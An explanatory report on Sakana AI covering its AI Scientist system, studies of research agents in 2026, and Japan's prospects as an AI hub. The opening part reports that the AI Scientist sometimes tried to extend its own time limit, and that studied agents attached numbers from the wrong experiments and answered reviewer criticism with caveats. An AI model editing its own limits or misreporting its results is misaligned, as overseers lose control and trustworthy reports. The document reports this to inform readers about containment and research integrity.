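Cheap AI-generated papers could overwhelm reviewers. A hundred submissions at $6 to $15 each would cost at most $1,500, but each would take up several reviewers' time. Sakana's own researchers raised this problem when they released version 1, and the accompanying preprint, *The AI Scientist* (2024), called for authors to label papers and reviews that are substantially AI-generated.

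Sakana puts watermarks on the system's papers and recommends that others do the same. It had permission from the conference and the organisers for the workshop experiment, and ethics approval from the University of British Columbia. Reviewers could decline to handle papers that might be AI-generated. These steps answer the complaint that Sakana experimented on reviewers without their consent. They do less to prevent a flood of AI-generated papers, because Sakana has published the code for both versions and a dishonest user has no reason to keep a watermark. Beel and colleagues suggest that AI-generated studies should come with complete logs as well as a label. The logs would include abandoned runs, so that others could trace how the system reached its results.

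The other worry is that the system runs code no person has read. The 2024 preprint reports that when experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to extend its own time limit instead of making the code faster. A longer limit was one way to finish the task, and the system was free to edit the code, so this behavior doesn't require a hidden motive. But it shows that a limit is unreliable if the program it restricts can change it. The preprint recommends running the system in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage. The team repeated this advice in 2026 and acknowledged that the system still had little containment of its own.

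### Research agents in late 2026

The AI Scientist was unusual in 2024. By 2026, general-purpose agents could also run experiments and write papers, and they did best on tasks that a program could score. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including agents that beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. Sakana's Darwin Gödel Machine also worked on such tasks.

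AI agents did less well at open-ended research in a test by Kirgis and colleagues. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, computing power for experiments, and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the money. Their own AI reviewers identified many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

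Larger studies found the same weakness in checking. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of agent software and model. The same failures recurred in all eight, and their common feature was that agents did not compare what they wrote with what they had found. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test of nine agents on fifteen open problems, in which only 21 of 135 papers passed an integrity check. In a sample checked by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real but came from the wrong experiment or measurement. Such errors are more innocent than invention but harder to catch, because the number does appear in the agent's files. The pass rate is uncertain, since a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

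*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study that bears directly on Sakana's belief in collective intelligence: teams of agents did worse than their best member. Fugu's results show that good coordination can do better than that on benchmarks, but research has no comparable score to guide the coordination.

These studies cover agents from mid-2026 or earlier, and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have appeared since. Their results also suggest that agents may be better suited to Ha's plan than to writing papers. A program can score a trained model, and agents are already good at raising such scores. People would still have to check that a higher score meant a better model, as Sakana learned from the AI CUDA Engineer.

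## Lux's case for Japan as an AI hub, and how it has fared

Lux's second bet was on Japan. In Lux's January 2024 announcement, Grace Isford and Brandon Reeves predicted that Japan would become "a pivotal hub in a new global axis of AI", with Sakana at the front of "a wave of excellent AI startups". Danny Crichton, who hosts Lux's podcast and writes its newsletter, explained most of the reasoning the same week.

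### The argument of January 2024

Crichton began by arguing that other countries did not want American companies to dominate AI as they had dominated digital technology for two decades. He pointed to state support for AI chips in the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan, and to laws that already divided the internet along national lines, such as India's ban on TikTok. These governments want what people now call sovereign AI, which a country builds or controls itself so that it doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

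Political support is of little use if the AI market has room for only two or three companies, but Crichton thought it had room for more than most people predicted. Established companies benefit from their data and well-known brands, but AI was still so young that a new way of building models could quickly win the market.

He also had a reason to expect new methods from outside California. In Lux Capital's *DC, Japan, and Space*, he wrote that researchers who live close together watch the same presentations at the same conferences and become convinced of a single approach. Distance, language and culture protect groups trying other approaches, one of which might make the next big discovery.

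Isford and Reeves also cited Japan's infrastructure, skilled workforce, quality of life, increasingly open immigration for technical talent, and alliance with the US. Crichton added that Japan's economy was recovering after decades of stagnation, and that Xi Jinping's crackdown on private business was turning investors from China towards the rest of Asia.

Crichton conceded that America "will almost certainly dominate the next generation of AI technology", but he expected a few winners elsewhere and thought Sakana would be one of them. The strength of American laboratories in 2026 therefore does not contradict Lux's claim, which depends on whether other countries, including Japan, also produce winners.

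### Government and corporate customers

The premise about governments has held up best. Japan's economy ministry and NEDO, a public agency that funds technology, run GENIAC, a programme to strengthen the country's generative AI. GENIAC supported research that went into a model Sakana announced in November 2026, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026).

Sakana also works with the defence ministry and its procurement agency on AI for intelligence analysis and on combining several AI technologies to speed up observation, reporting and resource allocation. When it launched its defence subsidiary, Sakana AI argued that Japan needs to develop, own and operate more of its critical defence technology at home. A foreign company cannot meet that requirement, which gives Sakana an advantage that does not depend on its research.

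Large companies have become customers too. Sakana reached an agreement with the bank MUFG in 2025. In 2026 it moved a joint project with the brokerage Daiwa Securities to full rollout and began building AI to support Daiwa's wealth-management work. Crichton had argued that Japan's keiretsu, the networks of allied companies and banks that dominate its major industries, left little room for fast innovation. But MUFG and Mitsubishi Electric, which both come from the Mitsubishi network, have invested in Sakana, so the keiretsu seem to have helped the company more than they hindered it.

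### How well foreign models know Japan

Another common argument for national AI is that foreign models work poorly in local languages. Isford, Reeves and Crichton did not make this argument in January 2024, but it matters for Sakana's business, and Sakana has since produced good evidence on it.

In November 2026 Sakana AI published JFinBench, a test of 321 questions from six Japanese exams in accounting, tax and finance. All the exams date from 2026, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the questions in training. Sakana tested twelve models, first without tools and then with web access and a computer terminal. These are the scores out of 100 for seven of them:

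| Model | Country | Open-weight | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | no | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | no | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | US | no | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | yes | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | yes | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | yes | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | yes | 58.2 | 75.1 |

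The best American models do very well on Japanese finance exams. The top two scored at least 96 on every exam except the one for tax accountants, where the best score was 79.4. The open-weight models did much worse, mostly because they lacked knowledge of Japanese rules and seldom because of arithmetic. A company that is free to use American models therefore has little need for a Japanese one for this work. The need is greater for an organisation that must run the model on its own computers, because it can use only models whose weights it can obtain.

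The twelve models on the full list come from nine companies, of which three are American, five Chinese and one French. This supports Crichton's view that there was room for more competitors. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. But most of the challengers came from China, which Crichton said investors were leaving. Investors' interest in the rest of Asia may have helped Sakana raise money, but it was a poor guide to where strong models would come from.

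None of the twelve models is Japanese. Sakana chose the models to test and left out its own, so the list is not a ranking of the whole industry.

### Distance and talent

Crichton's idea that distance protects original research is hard to test, because nobody can run the same laboratory in both Tokyo and San Francisco. It has some historical support. In a lecture that Sakana AI published in November 2026, Jürgen Schmidhuber credited Shun'ichi Amari with training a five-layer neural network as a whole in 1967, and Kunihiko Fukushima with the first convolutional neural network in 1979, a design that later became central to computer vision. Both men worked in Japan, far from the American centres of the field. Their work also shows that a country can produce a fundamental idea without building a leading industry from it.

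Sakana's history only partly supports the idea. Its evolutionary methods were unusual for an AI company, but David Ha had already worked on similar ones for Google in Tokyo. Distance from California may have helped him, but he did not need a Japanese employer to do that work.

Sakana has shown that a company in Tokyo can recruit well. Brown's *Sakana AI* estimated the company's team at about 157 people in June 2026, up from nine when Lux invested. Early recruits included Robert Tjarko Lange, who had worked at Google DeepMind and the Technical University of Berlin. Schmidhuber joined as an adviser in September 2026. Michael Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, and Tom Moran, a former CIA station chief, followed in November. Their advice on defence and cybersecurity is a practical benefit of the alliance Isford and Reeves had mentioned.

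Staffing a national industry is much harder than staffing one laboratory. Sakana said in 2024 that Japan had limited AI talent compared with China and the US. Banks, which are important customers for AI companies, are also short of technical staff. In May 2026 Japan's financial regulator and central bank told them that a large increase in IT staff was not realistic in the short term.

Takuya Akiba, Sakana's chief scientist, says the company now cares more about a team's concentration of talent than about its size. That is sensible for Sakana but does little to ease Japan's shortage of researchers. Hiring people like Akiba, who once worked at Preferred Networks, an older Japanese AI company, can strengthen Sakana without adding to the number of researchers in the country.

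### Namazu and its Chinese base model

Sakana's main Japanese-language model, Namazu, depends on Chinese work. Sakana AI confirms that it built the current version on Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot AI model. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, names Meta and DeepSeek as the sources instead. Sakana's account is more reliable for the version it has sold since August 2026. Faisal may be describing an earlier version, since Sakana has updated the model several times.

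Sakana argues in its defence that Japan should not copy the expensive approach. When it announced its Series B, it questioned whether scaling was the right way for "a nation with limited resources" to build sovereign AI. It makes a similar case to customers, arguing that the best closed models are expensive, while unmodified open models leave doubts about their quality and how they handle data. Sakana intends Namazu to fill the gap between them.

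After post-training, Namazu beat Kimi K2.6 at following instructions in Japanese and at translating between Japanese and English. The model's score on FairPoliticsQA, a test of whether answers avoid favouring one country's values, rose from 34.1% to 56.3%, though Sakana wrote the test itself.

Whether Namazu counts as sovereign depends on which risk a customer is worried about. Sakana has its own copy of the weights, so Moonshot cannot switch the model off. But Sakana did not choose the data Moonshot trained the model on, and it cannot make a much better Namazu until someone else releases a better open model.

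OpenRouter's listing, *Sakana Namazu* (2026), states that processing entirely within Japan "is not guaranteed" and that Sakana may train on customers' inputs unless they opt out. For a ministry or a bank, these terms could be a bigger problem than the origin of the model's weights.

Namazu Small, the model that GENIAC supported, should help with this. It has 30 billion parameters, and Sakana plans to offer a version that customers can run on their own computers. But Sakana built it on a model from Nvidia, so it replaces a Chinese base model with an American one. Sakana has done much the same with Fugu. To meet customers' sovereignty requirements, it used Google's Gemma 4 as the base for a version of the Fugu model that directs the others.

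### Why Sakana decided to pre-train

In October 2026 Sakana announced a family of language models, provisionally named Sawara, that it will pre-train from scratch. Akiba said Sakana would start training the small version in December and, if all went well, release its weights in spring 2027. A larger version is to follow later that year.

This looks like a reversal for a company that had presented avoiding such training as a strength. One explanation is that Sakana found it could not offer real sovereignty without it. Ha now says Japan's AI sovereignty depends on pre-training, post-training and orchestration, which means directing several models at once. Akiba says that starting from scratch gives Sakana control over all the training data and methods. It will also let Sakana study every stage of a model's development, which it wants to do for its research on self-improving AI.

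In Sakana's own tests, Namazu Small did better on average across 25 benchmarks than an Nvidia model four times its size. But it improved little on questions it had to answer from memory, even though Sakana had continued its pre-training as well as its post-training. JFinBench found that open-weight models were weakest in this kind of knowledge. A developer that wants a model to know Japanese law may therefore do better to choose the training data from the beginning.

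However, a small Sawara might not solve that problem, because among the nine open-weight models in JFinBench, those with more parameters generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82. Giving a model tools is a cheaper remedy. Kimi K2.6 gained almost 16 points without further training when it had web access and a terminal, which is often a sign that a model can look up a rule it has not memorised.

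The other explanation is that pre-training has become affordable. Ha told CNBC that training from scratch was becoming feasible and that Sakana had deliberately avoided it three years earlier (杨, 2026, *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产*). Akiba says the cost has fallen because data, software and training methods are easier to obtain and AI agents can now do part of the research.

His argument relies on the difference between the final training run and the experiments that lead up to it. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that final runs took about 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development. Most of the rest went on trial and error. Akiba describes progress as computing power multiplied by research efficiency, which is how much a team learns from each experiment. A small team with excellent researchers and many AI agents could then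 make up for some of its lack of chips.

The same formula shows how hard it would be for Sakana to catch up. If Sakana learned three times as much from each experiment as a rival with fifty times its computing power, the rival would still progress almost seventeen times as fast. The rival could also use its own AI agents, which might be better than Sakana's. Akiba's argument makes it plausible that Sakana can train a useful model for Japanese customers, but it gives little reason to expect one that matches the leading American models.

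Affordability explains the timing better than sovereignty does. Sakana already wanted sovereign AI for Japan in November 2025, when it was still arguing against expensive model training. Sakana says training has become cheaper since then. Sovereignty better explains why it wants to spend money on training at all, when it could keep adapting other companies' models.

Pre-training may also have a commercial motive. Faisal quotes Ha as calling it "the only thing [left] for us to become a full-stack company", one that builds every layer of its technology. Being full-stack would be useful to show investors if Sakana goes public in autumn 2027, as *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* reported it might.

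### One successful company and a national hub

Sakana's success fits Lux's prediction that Japan would become an AI hub, but it would also fit Japan having just one exceptional AI company. A hub needs many companies, and people who move between them or leave to start new ones. Sakana could do well from defence and banking contracts even if most other Japanese AI startups failed.

There are some modest signs of a wider industry. Preferred Networks wrote the instruction-following test that Sakana used for Namazu. Antler, a global venture firm that invests in very young companies, began its seventh Tokyo programme in November 2026 with founders from more than ten countries. A month later, Sakana offered eligible companies in Antler's portfolio up to $1,500 each in credit for its models. These signs do not show how many of the new companies work on AI or whether any will grow large, so Lux's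 "wave" remains a prediction.

Japan's best opportunity may lie in robots and factories. Schmidhuber argued in his lecture that no country yet leads in AI for the physical world, and that Japan made more than half of the world's robots in 2002. That figure is old, and companies that build good robots may not be good at building the software that controls them. But Japan's manufacturers have equipment and experience that a software company in California would find hard to copy. Ha told TechCrunch that Sakana's long-term aim for Sawara was manufacturing and physical AI. If Sakana releases Sawara's weights as planned, other Japanese companies will be able to build on the model too.
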